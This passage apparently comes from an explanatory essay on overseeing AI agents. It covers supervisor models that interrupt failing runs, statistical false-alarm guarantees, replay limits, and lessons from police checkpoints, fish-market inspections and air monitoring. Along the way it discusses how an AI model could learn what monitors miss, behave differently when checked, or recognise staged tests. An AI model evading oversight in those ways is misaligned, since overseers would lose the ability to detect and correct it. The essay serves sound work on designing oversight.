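| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
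| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

All five supervisors interrupted nearly every failing run, so they differed mainly in when they interrupted and what they did. The top two performed too similarly to rank, and they also wrote the most reasoning per decision. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small, open-weight model, which suggests that checking every irreversible action doesn't require a flagship model.

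All the failing runs came from three weaker agents, and 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger fourth, so the supervisors could in principle have flagged failing runs by recognizing the weaker agents' style. To check, Canale and Soulis added more successful runs by the weaker agents. The supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker agents' successes and 18% of the stronger agent's, whereas relying on style would have produced more false alarms for the weaker agents.

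GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw the whole run and knew that it had failed, compared with 30.6 points when it intervened live. In its live interventions on failing runs, it tended to step in early, and 81% of the time it made the agent read a document or an order instead of redoing the pending action. The agent could then read the document and still make the same mistake later, after the supervisor had used its only intervention. A supervisor that can step in several times might lose less by acting early.

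The errors in this test were unintentional and came from small models in one simulated business. A single model produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect failures from the stronger agent. In 210 attempts, they found only three tasks that it failed repeatedly, and it usually succeeded on all three when they replayed the runs.

### Guarantees against false alarms

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, limit how often a monitor stops runs that would have succeeded. At each step their monitor either gives a warning ($X_s=1$) or does not ($X_s=0$), according to simple rules about events such as tool errors and repeated actions. One warning proves little, so the method accumulates evidence:

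$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}}.$$

Here $p_0$ is a reference rate of warnings for runs that need no help, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly each warning counts. The overseer intervenes when the evidence, $E_t$, reaches $1/\alpha$. In the experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.01, $p_0$ was 0.78 and $\lambda$ was about 0.33. Each warning multiplies the evidence by about 1.07, and each step without one multiplies it by 0.77. Starting from 1, the evidence reaches the threshold of 100 after 73 warnings in a row, and one step without a warning cancels the effect of about four warnings.

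The evidence against a run is like a gambler's money, starting at 1 and changing with each bet. If a healthy run gives warnings at a rate of at most $p_0$, each bet is fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 and causes a false alarm is at most 1%. If up to 10% of healthy runs exceed that rate, the chance of a false alarm is at most 11%. When the rules and the reference rate are learned from a limited set of past runs, the bound must also allow for learning error. The proof assumes that future runs resemble past ones of the same type and that leaving out one training run would change the monitor's behaviour very little. An agent that changes its behaviour in response to oversight would violate the first assumption.

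Chen and colleagues trained the monitor on 180 runs of a small coding agent and tested it on 120 others. It stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. The false-alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs the 95% interval extends from about 3% to 35%. Stopping runs early saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Of the runs that continued, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% without the monitor, but the agent solved fewer tasks, 19 instead of 22.

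The guarantee covers false alarms, where the monitor interrupts a run that needed no help. It does not cover whether an interruption helps, which depends on the action taken. Once the monitor is in use, the overseer can no longer count false alarms, because the stopped runs never finish. Ignoring a random tenth of the alarms and letting those runs finish would allow the overseer to estimate the total, by multiplying the number of false alarms among them by ten.

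### When nobody can reset the environment

Replay works for household games, simulated shops, and coding tasks inside a container (a sealed copy of a computer system that a program can rebuild from scratch). It does not work once an agent has emailed a customer or paid a supplier, because the overseer can't return either of them to their earlier state. The back-office replays were exact only because the whole business was software. They show what would have happened in that simulation, but a real shop might react differently.

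Even after a perfect reset, the agent may act differently. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, rebuilt coding sessions in fresh containers and let either the same model or a different one continue. The rebuilt sessions were nearly exact, with 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands returning the same status code. But when the smaller of the two models continued its own sessions, more than 90% of the runs departed from the original, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the model always choose the most likely next word. An overseer therefore needs several continuations of each action, or many decision points, to distinguish the effect of an intervention from chance.

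The result of a handover can also be predicted without running it, from a log in which the second model did the whole task itself. Gonuguntla compared such predictions with real handovers. In five cases either the prediction or the real run was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. There were only five such cases because both models solved very few tasks. The predictions were wrong because the real runs diverged from the logs. After an early handover from the smaller model to the larger one, only 3% of the remaining steps in the smaller model's log matched the real run.

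The other substitute is a simulator that predicts how the environment would respond. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning one from old runs and letting the new agent act inside it, which avoids the unstable weights. But the overseer then loses a known source of truth. Unlike extra replays, which reduce the noise in a replayed outcome, extra simulated runs make the estimate more precise without correcting the simulator's errors. Jiang and Li add that the size of the resulting bias is generally hard to judge from the data.

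Errors in simulated tools or users can change whether a planner interrupts the agent. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tests, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Suppose a human clerk would complete 75%, with the same utilities as before and a penalty of 0.05 for handing over. Handing over is then worth 0.45. Continuing is worth 0.27 with real customers but 0.56 with simulated ones, so a planner who trusts the simulator lets the agent continue and loses 0.18 per task. If the planner had also simulated the clerk's work with the same easy-going customers, both values might have been too high, and some of the error would have cancelled when the planner compared them.

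An overseer who can run some real trials can use both the simulator and the records. The simulator supplies the prediction $\hat r$ in the doubly robust estimator, and the trials correct it. If the overseer lets the agent continue on a random tenth of 10,000 tasks, the corrected estimate of the agent's success rate has no bias and a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the agent falls well short of the 72.5% needed to match the clerk. For failures too serious to allow even once, the overseer cannot run such trials and has to rely on the simulator alone.

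## Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

An overseer who lets an agent continue on a random tenth of its tasks learns how the agent behaves under the present policy. That is enough to evaluate a new policy if the agent would behave the same way under it. Drunk drivers change their behaviour, because they can take another road when the police set up a checkpoint. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) carried out the whole planning procedure with such offenders. They ran a field experiment with the state police of Rajasthan, in India, fitted a model of how drivers learn about checkpoints to the results, and used it to search for the best way to place checkpoints.

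The trial covered 223 police stations, 40 in a pilot in 2010 and 183 in the main round in 2011. Each station's chief first ranked the three best spots for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned the stations to three groups. In 75 areas, the police were to hold every checkpoint at the best spot, on the same day of the week where possible. In another 72, checkpoints rotated among the three spots on random days, and the remaining 76 had no campaign. The main round also varied the number of checkpoints (one, two or three evenings a week) and the length of the campaign (two to three months). Drivers had seen almost no enforcement before, and surveyors who spent 925 nights in the areas without a campaign saw only seven checkpoints.

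### Fewer accidents, but only with rotation

Across all areas with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% over the campaign and the following three months. The paper's abstract attributes these falls to rotation, but they are averages that include areas with fixed checkpoints. Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 35% and deaths by 36%, although the result for deaths is less certain (p < 0.08). Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. An earlier version of the paper, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019), reported reductions of 29% and 30% from rotation, partly because it averaged over ordinary officers and special teams.

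Some people may have started drinking earlier in the day. In the areas with rotation, daytime accidents rose by about half as much as night-time accidents fell, but the rise was within the margin of error.

The number of drivers caught would have been a misleading measure of success. At fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer drunk drivers as the weeks went by, but accidents did not fall significantly, so many drivers had probably changed roads rather than stopped driving drunk. At rotating checkpoints, the number caught held steady while accidents fell. Similarly, an overseer who sees fewer flags after tightening one check on an AI system needs a measure of harm that does not depend on that check to tell whether harm has fallen.

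### Drivers who learn by trying roads

In the model, a potential drunk driver decides each night whether to stay at home or to drive on one of three roads. Staying at home is worth 0, and driving drunk on road $r$ is worth

$$u_r = d_r - \pi\,\lambda_r\,c,$$

plus a random amount that changes from night to night. Here $d_r$ is the appeal of the road and $c$ is the cost of meeting a checkpoint. The driver believes that a crackdown is under way with probability $\pi$ and that, if so, road $r$ has a checkpoint on a given night with probability $\lambda_r$.

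Economists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines, because each choice brings information as well as a payoff. Drivers know nothing about the crackdown until they first meet a checkpoint. After that, each trip on road $r$ changes their belief about it to

$$\lambda_r' = \frac{\alpha_r + I}{\alpha_r + \beta_r + 1},$$

where $I$ is 1 if they met a checkpoint and 0 if they didn't. The old belief was $\alpha_r/(\alpha_r+\beta_r)$, and the sum $\alpha_r+\beta_r$ works like the number of nights of experience behind it. Drivers who stay at home see nothing, but they assume that the crackdown may have ended in the meantime.

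Banerjee and colleagues estimated 12 parameters. Four were the appeal of each road and the cost of a checkpoint. The other eight were the starting value and strength of four beliefs, one about each road and one about how soon crackdowns end. For each area, they simulated 5,000 drivers facing the checkpoints held there and adjusted the parameters to bring simulated accidents and arrests close to the real ones.

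The fitted drivers believed a crackdown had a 20.7% chance of ending each night, so they expected it to end within days. They initially put the chance of meeting a checkpoint at 14.5% on road 1 (the police chief's first choice), 11.9% on road 2 and 6.2% on road 3. Their estimate for road 3 rested on almost no experience, so after a single trip they expected a checkpoint there either every night or never, depending on whether they had met one. In the model, fixed checkpoints failed because drivers tried road 3, saw no police and kept using it. The estimate for road 2 carried the weight of about eight nights of experience, so a trip without a checkpoint lowered it only from 11.9% to 10.6%.

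The evidence for this account is incomplete. In a final round of checks on road 2, the police caught 32% fewer drunk drivers in the fixed-checkpoint areas than in areas without a campaign. This fits the model, though the average difference was within the margin of error. The paper has no counts of drivers on road 3 in the fixed-checkpoint areas, so the claim that drivers moved there is an inference from the model.

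The estimated disutility of meeting a checkpoint was 72,130, on a scale where the random variation from night to night is about 1, so a faint suspicion is enough to keep a driver at home. After a driver meets a checkpoint on road 1 and then stays in, the chance they assign to the crackdown continuing falls by about a fifth each night, yet the expected disutility of using road 1 stays above 1 for about 48 nights. The 72,130 estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 63,014, but halving it would shorten this period by only three nights.

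### The policy computed from the model

Banerjee and colleagues gave each station 20 checkpoints to use within 120 days, roughly what the police could manage. The search varied the length of the campaign and the share of checkpoints on roads other than road 1. The best policy lasted 100 days and put 12 of the 20 checkpoints on roads 2 and 3, where fewer people drove drunk than on road 1. The model predicted that this policy would reduce drink-driving by 67%, or by 72% if the police also announced the start of the campaign.

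Spreading the checkpoints has little downside in this model because the roads are almost equally popular. Before the campaign, an estimated 26% of potential offenders drove drunk on road 1 on a given night, 25% on road 2 and 21% on road 3.

### If drivers learned faster or slower

The police can wait at road 1 if drivers learn slowly and keep coming there, but they have to cover the other roads too if drivers learn quickly. Duflo and colleagues reason that if everyone knew at once when a crackdown began and ended, the police should check just often enough to keep people at home, for as long as the budget allows.

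Comparing the two versions of the paper gives a rough test of how the best policy changes with the speed of learning, because the estimates changed so much between them. Neither version shows the effect of changing only the speed of learning.

| | 2019 estimates | 2024 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of a checkpoint on road 2 | 0.6% | 11.9% |
| Nights of experience behind that belief | 8,807 | 8 |
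| Nights of experience behind the belief about how soon crackdowns end | 21 | 1,919 |
| Best length of campaign | 82 of 90 days | 100 of 120 days |
| Best share of checkpoints away from road 1 | 65% | 60% |
| Predicted fall in drink-driving | 36% | 67% |

The recommended policy hardly changed, even though drivers learned about road 2 far more slowly in one set of estimates than in the other. (An even earlier calculation, in the trial's registry entry, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, 2017), put 50% of checkpoints on the roads with less crime.) The similarity between the two policies is somewhat reassuring, but both sets of estimates come from the same trial and the same kind of model, so they could share a structural error. The predicted benefit nearly doubled, so it is much less dependable than the policy.

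Drivers' initial expectations can reverse the recommendation. Banerjee and colleagues also computed the best policy for drivers whose beliefs about the police's habits are accurate and so firm that experience hardly changes them. For these drivers, the best campaign lasted only 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on road 1, and was predicted to reduce drink-driving by 97%. They already know that roads 2 and 3 have some checkpoints, so the police only need to show as many people as possible that the crackdown has begun.

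Slow learning does not always favour road 1. If drivers were equally sure that the police never checked road 3, they would move there, and checkpoints on it would catch them without deterring them. The 20-day policy also needs a checkpoint every night, but the police had said they could run at most three a week. Allowing for missed checkpoints made the best campaign about twice as long.

### Replaying the trial instead of testing the policy

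Banerjee and colleagues report no field test of the policies they computed. All the variation in enforcement came from the trial, so they had no separate data for checking the model and instead used it to simulate the trial. Simulated night-time accidents fell by 13% with fixed checkpoints and 19% with rotation, whereas the measured falls were 8% and 35%. The margins of error are wide enough that neither measured figure on its own contradicts the model. The model ranks the two policies correctly but reproduces only about a fifth of the measured gap between them. In the 2019 version, the same comparison slightly favoured fixed checkpoints.

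The 100-day policy is close to something the police tried, since rotation put about two-thirds of checkpoints away from road 1 for up to three months. The 20-day policy is unlike anything in the trial, so its predicted 97% deserves much less trust.

### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized how economists used models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. The people in the data were responding to the old policy and would behave differently under a new one. A standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Governments could use this pattern to raise employment only temporarily, because once people expected higher inflation, they allowed for it in wages and prices. According to *rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*,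 the usual simulations changed the policy but did not let expectations respond.

The same mistake would have led the Rajasthan police to choose fixed checkpoints. In a simulator where drivers never change roads, the best plan would be to put every checkpoint on road 1, and rotating them would be predicted to catch about 8% fewer drunk drivers. In the trial, rotating checkpoints caught about 10% more per night, though the difference was within the margin of error, and only rotation significantly reduced accidents.

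Banerjee and colleagues avoid this mistake by estimating what drivers want and believe, then computing their behaviour from that. The method still relies on those estimates staying valid when the policy changes. The appeal of each road may well stay the same, but drivers might change how long they expect a crackdown to last. According to senior officers, past traffic crackdowns had consisted of only one or two checkpoints, which is probably why drivers expected this one to be short. If the police ran a 100-day campaign every year, drivers would come to expect long campaigns, and the policy computed for the first could be wrong for later ones.

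In machine learning, Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in 2020 as performative prediction. As *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarizes their work, predictions that guide decisions change the outcomes they are meant to predict. Write $D(\theta)$ for the data that arise when decisions follow model $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the model's error on a data point $z$. A model $\theta_S$ is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces:

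$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Refitting a stable model to new data leaves it unchanged, but the policy based on it can still be bad. In the earlier review example, a review adds 1 to the loss and a missed harmful action adds 200. Suppose that 5% of the AI's actions are harmful when nobody checks, and that this rate falls linearly to zero as the share reviewed rises to 100%. The overseer reviews a share of actions equal to ten times the forecast harm rate. If the forecast is 3.3%, the overseer reviews a third of actions, which brings the actual harm rate to 3.3% and makes the forecast correct. The loss is then 4.8 per action, but reviewing 95% of actions would reduce it to just under 1.

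*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass demanding calibration tests on the outcomes it influences and still have the highest possible expected loss. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that institutions should keep adjusting as people respond, rather than look for stable points. The Rajasthan campaign also needed continued effort. Its effect wore off over about 91 days after the last checkpoint, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*.

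### Measuring the response by varying the policy

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention with causal effects. If the overseer in the review example has always reviewed a fifth of actions, the records show a harm rate of 4% but not whether the AI is responding to review. Suppose instead that the overseer reviews a fifth of actions in some randomly chosen deployments and three-fifths in others, and the harm rates settle at 4% and 2%. The overseer can then measure the response, which is a drop of half a percentage point in the harm rate for each additional tenth of actions reviewed.

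Random assignment did the same job in Rajasthan. If the police had chosen where to hold checkpoints, they might have held more where drink-driving was worst, and checkpoints would have seemed to cause accidents. Each part of the design helped to measure a different part of the response:

- The catch on each road at the start of the campaign showed which roads drunk drivers preferred.
- The fall in the catch as checkpoints accumulated showed how fast drivers learned.
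- The final checks on road 2 showed whether checkpoints on road 1 had made drivers wary of other roads.
- The different end dates showed how soon people went back to driving drunk.

The police carried out only 63% of the checkpoints that surveyors went to observe, and they may have made more effort where the problem was worse. Banerjee and colleagues used the randomly assigned schedule to correct for this. They could not separate the effect of changing roads from the effect of changing days, because fixed checkpoints were predictable in both respects. (The inspections of Chilean fish markets, the next case, say more about predictable schedules.)

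The researchers also randomized whole police areas instead of single checkpoints, because drivers respond to the general pattern of enforcement where they live. They found no robust sign that a campaign in one area affected its neighbours. Groups may be harder to separate with AI. A company could review more actions for some customers than for others, but if it trains one model on the records from all of them, the model may adapt to the average review rate. The harm rate would then be the same in both groups, even if the AI responded strongly to oversight. To measure that response, the company would have to train separate copies of the model under different review rates.

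## Fish-market inspections in Chile

Fish vendors in Chile could learn where inspectors were likely to be, as drivers in Rajasthan did with the police, and they could also learn how to pass an inspection. Chile bans the catching and sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and badly overfished species, every September, when the fish reproduce. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with Sernapesca, the national fisheries service, to test ways of enforcing the ban (*Slippery Fish*, 2022). Fishermen are hard to police because they go out at night from hundreds of coastal villages, so the inspectors checked the outdoor markets where vendors sell the catch. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

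Vendors travel between markets in groups called circuits, and usually set up in each market on the same days every week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspection. Inspectors visited 39 of these on a regular weekly schedule and the other 44 on days that varied from week to week. Separately, the researchers scheduled two visits a week for 34 of the 83 circuits and one for the other 49. Some circuits also got a campaign asking consumers not to buy hake.

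The researchers measured sales by sending 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties, who looked like the markets' usual customers. They made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake even when none was on display. The shoppers did not know which markets were due for inspection, and the inspectors did not know about the study.

### What each schedule achieved

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the share of stalls selling hake fell than it did in circuits with neither inspections nor the campaign. "All hake" includes fish that vendors hid or passed off as frozen. The figures for visible hake under each schedule come from an earlier version of the paper, *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019).

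| Policy | Fall in visible hake | Fall in all hake | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer campaign only | 13 | 13 | $4.98 |
| Inspections only | 18 | 13 | $6.05 |
| Inspections, predictable | 9 | 6 | $13.11 |
| Inspections, unpredictable | 24 | 19 | $4.51 |
| Inspections, once a week | 20 | 16 | $4.13 |
| Inspections, twice a week | 6 | 7 | $17.79 |

Predictable inspections had no statistically detectable effect. Unpredictable inspections did better (p = 0.036 for all hake). They cost 10% more to run because inspectors had to be on call for longer, but they cost about a third as much per fish saved.

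The result for frequency is much weaker. The nine-point gap between weekly and twice-weekly visits could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The inspectors also made fewer visits than planned. According to their logs, the once-a-week circuits averaged 1.4 visits over the month, and more than a third got none. The twice-a-week circuits averaged 4.1.

### Why more inspections may have done less

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the frequency result with a model in which each visit teaches vendors how inspection works. Suppose a vendor earns $v$ from selling hake, expects a visit with probability $q$, and pays a fine $F$ if caught. Selling openly is worth

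$$v - qF,$$

and selling from a hiding place is worth

$$v - k - q(1-e)F,$$

where $k$ is the cost of hiding the fish and $e$ is the chance that hiding it avoids the fine. A visit raises the vendor's estimate of $q$, which discourages selling. It also raises $e$, because the vendor sees where the inspectors look and what they let pass.

In the researchers' simulations, the average vendor earns 1, the fine is 18, hiding costs 0.1, and an experienced vendor avoids 70% of fines. Selling openly stops being worthwhile once the chance of a visit exceeds 5.6%. For a vendor who has learned to hide, the threshold is 16.7%, so inspectors must visit three times as often to have the same effect. Visiting in 50% of periods worked better than visiting in 30% at first, worse between about the 12th and 24th periods, and better again once vendors had little left to learn.

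The mystery shoppers saw vendors adapt. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and said it was frozen hake caught legally in August, and inspectors usually let this pass. By the end of September, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were doing one or the other, and after a fourth visit almost all were. Hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other schedule.

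But hiding can't explain why frequent inspections did worse than weekly ones. If they had mainly taught vendors to hide their sales, visible sales should have fallen at least as far as the 20 points seen under weekly visits, but they fell by only 6. Vendors may have learned which days were safe or that inspectors were lenient, or the difference may be noise. The researchers had not planned their tests of learning before they collected the data.

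The ban already covered frozen hake, so Sernapesca could have closed one loophole by fining vendors who sold it. An overseer therefore shouldn't simply check less. If inspectors keep missing the same thing, changing what they look for may help more than changing how often they visit.

### A campaign that did not depend on catching anyone

For the consumer campaign, Sernapesca mailed letters to about 20,000 addresses, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters. In the model, the campaign lowers $v$, the profit from selling hake, so vendors have less reason to sell it no matter how well they can hide it. On average, the campaign reduced sales as much as inspections did, and the shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake in circuits that had only the campaign.

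In theory the two policies should reinforce each other, because a vendor with less to gain is deterred by a smaller chance of inspection. In the trial, using both cut sales by 14 points, hardly more than either did alone, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a moderate benefit from combining them.

The government expanded the campaign because of the results, according to J-PAL's *Information and enforcement to reduce overfishing*. The best inspection schedules were slightly cheaper per fish saved, but vendors might have found new ways around them, and Sernapesca would have had to keep revising the inspections.

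### What the inspectors' records would have shown

Inspectors recorded illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak put this at about a third of the rate the shoppers found. A planner who relied on the inspectors' logs would have thought the ban was working much better than it was.

Missing the hidden fish is enough to change which policy looks best. If the cost calculation counts only visible hake, inspections cost $4.42 per fish saved and the campaign $4.87. Counting all hake reverses the order, to $6.05 and $4.98. (The estimates are too imprecise to be sure which policy is really cheaper.)

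Visible sales ranked the inspection schedules correctly only because shoppers also came on days when the inspectors did not. An inspector with a fixed schedule visits only on days that vendors have learned to avoid. The paper does not break down the inspectors' findings by schedule, but its model shows what to expect. Suppose each vendor sells in two markets, and profits from hake are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Vendors know the chance of a visit at each market and have learned to hide fish as well as they ever will.

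| Chance of a visit | Stalls selling hake | Inspected stalls where inspectors find it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% at one market, none at the other | 50% | 0% |
| 20% at each market | 32% | 10% |
| 20% at one market, none at the other | 66% | 10% |
| 10% at each market | 86% | 26% |

With a 20% chance of a visit, for example, selling is worthwhile only for the 32% of vendors who earn more than 1.18. These vendors all hide their fish, and the inspectors find 30% of it.

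The first two rows have the same number of visits. Spreading the visits over both markets leaves fewer stalls selling hake, but inspectors find more violations. A planner whose simulator treated these findings as the true rate of sales would wrongly favour the fixed schedule. To avoid this mistake, the planner needs a measure of sales that does not depend on when or where the inspectors look.

### Air monitors that sampled one day in six

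A second test of a known schedule comes from the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to check whether counties meet its limits on fine particles in the air. Running a monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, so the agency let many sites use the cheaper schedule. It published the monitoring dates a year ahead.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a satellite that measured particles in the air every morning to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Monitoring followed a six-day cycle, which falls on every day of the week in turn, so weekly patterns in traffic or industry can't explain a difference between the two sets of days.

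Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% when the previous month's readings had been above the annual limit. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared at sites where the EPA retired a monitor. The gap may be partly because local governments were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy.

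Pollution fell on monitored days, and there was little sign that it rose on other days to compensate. The known schedule therefore probably did not make the air worse, but it made the readings too low. With a 7% gap between monitored and unmonitored days, the average over all six days is 5.8% higher than the reading on the monitored day. If particles at ground level follow the same pattern, the true level would be about 15.3 micrograms per cubic metre when the reading is 14.5, which is above the annual limit of 15. The legal test used a three-year average, which would reduce the effect of an error that occurred only in bad months.

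More frequent air monitoring seemed to help, whereas more frequent monitoring in Chile seemed to do harm. At sites that sampled one day in three, the average pollution gap between sampled and unsampled days was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a gap at some of them. One likely reason is that the schedule was already public and a filter collects whatever is in the air, so polluters learned nothing from the extra sampling and had fewer unwatched days.

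*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents evidence that some local governments distort the record in another way, by shutting air monitors down when they expect the air to get worse. A satellite gives the regulator a record that those governments do not control.

### When a predictable schedule is good enough

Unpredictable inspection can spread a small staff too thinly. In the last two rows of the hake table, the inspectors can make only half as many visits. If they concentrate on one market, 66% of stalls sell hake, compared with 86% if they divide their time. In this example, a fixed schedule is better whenever the chances of a visit at the two markets add up to less than a third.

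Predictability also matters less if the people or firms being inspected can't adjust in time. Zou found that large pollution gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which usually have spare capacity and can move production to another day. The power industry emits more particles but was not linked to large gaps, perhaps because coal plants often run around the clock.

Surprise can also be impractical. Air monitors used filters that staff had to collect and send to a laboratory, which was hard to do at random and on short notice. The EPA could have drawn random dates at the start of each year, but it would have had to give them to the local governments, which had reasons to want low readings. Zou suggests replacing the filters with instruments that measure continuously.

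Announcing how often inspections will happen can help, even when the dates should stay secret. Vendors in the Chilean simulations start out expecting a visit in 5% of periods, as confidently as if they had learned this from 40 periods of experience. If the true rate is 20%, they need another 140 periods before their estimate reaches 16.7%, the point at which the average vendor gives up hidden sales. An announcement could have the same effect in a day if vendors believed it. It would backfire if they had been expecting more inspections than were coming.

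Announcements also help honest people, who can't follow a rule they don't know about. In Chilean markets with neither policy, 7% of the consumers surveyed mentioned the hake ban without being asked. The campaign raised this share by about 15 percentage points. An overseer can publish the rules, the penalties and the overall rate of checking without revealing which actions it will check.

### From vendors to AI systems

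The percentages from Chile are no guide to how much an AI's behaviour would change. Vendors stood to earn money from hake and to lose two weeks' income if caught, and an AI system may have no comparable motive. (Evidence on whether AI models respond to monitoring comes in the next section.)

AI systems may also learn about oversight differently from the fish vendors. Most vendors seem to have learned from inspections of their own circuit, though about 4% of vendors in nearby uninspected markets also hid or froze fish. An AI agent with no memory between sessions cannot learn from one check to the next. But if its developer trains later versions on the misbehaviour that monitors caught, a single round of training could teach every copy what the monitors miss. In that case, how the developer uses the results could matter more than the number of checks.

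The problem of the unvisited market applies more directly to AI oversight. A model that could tell it was working in the internal traffic that Anthropic checks at a rate of only 0.02% would be much like a vendor at a market that inspectors rarely visit. Software can check every action more cheaply than inspectors can visit every stall. Checking every action would remove the inspection schedule, but a model could still learn what the monitor fails to recognize.

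An overseer can also use the mystery-shopper method by measuring misbehaviour with staged tests or a separate monitor and keeping the results out of both the main monitor and the AI's training. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak never told Sernapesca which vendors had sold hake to the shoppers, to protect the vendors' privacy. As a result, vendors weren't fined for these sales, which could have taught them to be wary of strangers. Staged tests of an AI system lose this advantage if the model recognizes them.

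## Audit rules computed against agents who respond to them

Game theorists plan audits by modelling how agents will respond to them, much as the simulator in the Rajasthan study included drivers' responses to checkpoints. In the usual model, the overseer first commits to a probability of auditing each kind of claim or action. Each agent knows these probabilities and does what is best for itself given them. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Kim, Neoh and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose it as a framework for AI oversight, with auditors, evaluators and deployers committing first.

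### The audit rate at which lying stops paying

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives a small example that fits a benefits office. Half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, but only the applicants know which. The office can audit claims for the larger payment at a cost of 1 each, and it collects a penalty of 4 whenever an audit exposes a false claim. It has no reason to audit claims for the smaller payment, because nobody gains by asking for less.

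If the office audits a fraction $p$ of the larger claims, an applicant entitled to 1 can expect $2-4p$ from a false claim. That is more than 1 whenever $p$ is below 0.25, so everyone claims the larger payment below this rate and claims honestly above it.

The office values a correct small payment at 3, a correct large payment at 4, and a payment on a false claim at nothing. After subtracting payments and audit costs and adding penalties, its average value per applicant is

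$$V_{\text{honest}}=\tfrac12(3-1)+\tfrac12(4-2-p)=2-\tfrac p2,$$

$$V_{\text{lying}}=\tfrac12(0-2+4p-p)+\tfrac12(4-2-p)=p.$$

At audit rates just above 0.25, the value to the office is close to 1.875. At exactly 0.25, the applicants are indifferent between lying and honesty. Das and colleagues assume that they then do whatever is worst for the office, which reduces its value to 0.25. So no audit rate is best. A rate of 0.251 beats 0.26, and 0.2501 beats 0.251, but 0.25 is far worse than any of them. The paper's algorithm therefore picks a rate slightly above 0.25, with a value as close to 1.875 as the user asks.

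### A small error in what agents gain

Suppose the simulator has a small error and understates applicants' payoff from a false claim by 0.1. Applicants then do better by lying whenever $2.1-4p$ is more than 1, which means at any audit rate $p$ below 0.275. An office that planned an audit rate of 0.26 expects a value of 1.87 but gets a value of 0.26.

| Audit rate | Value if the line is at 0.25 | Value if the line is at 0.275 |
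|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.26 | 1.87 | 0.26 |
| 0.30 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 0.40 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The regret at the planned audit rate of 0.26 is about 1.60, because the office could have had nearly 1.86 by auditing slightly more than 27.5% of the larger claims. Half the error would have done the same damage, since an extra gain of 0.05 puts the line at 0.2625, still above the planned rate. An error here causes no loss until it moves the line past the planned rate, and then the office loses most of the value it could have had. In the earlier review example, the loss instead grew in proportion to the error in the harm rate.

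The planner also makes this accident more likely, because the best rate in the simulator is always right next to the line. If the simulator is right, a rate of 0.30 does only 0.02 worse than 0.26, so the wider margin is worth having if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the true line lies between the two. If the office thinks the extra gain could be anything from 0 to 0.1, worst-case planning and minimax regret both give a rate just above 0.275.

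The margin does fall entirely on honest people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) considers audits that sometimes flag honest applicants by mistake, and shows that once nobody cheats, more auditing only adds to these mistakes. In the benefits example, suppose one audit in 20 wrongly flags an honest claim, at a cost of 10. Raising the audit rate from 0.26 to 0.30 then costs 0.03 per applicant instead of 0.02, which is still small compared with the loss of 1.6 it avoids.

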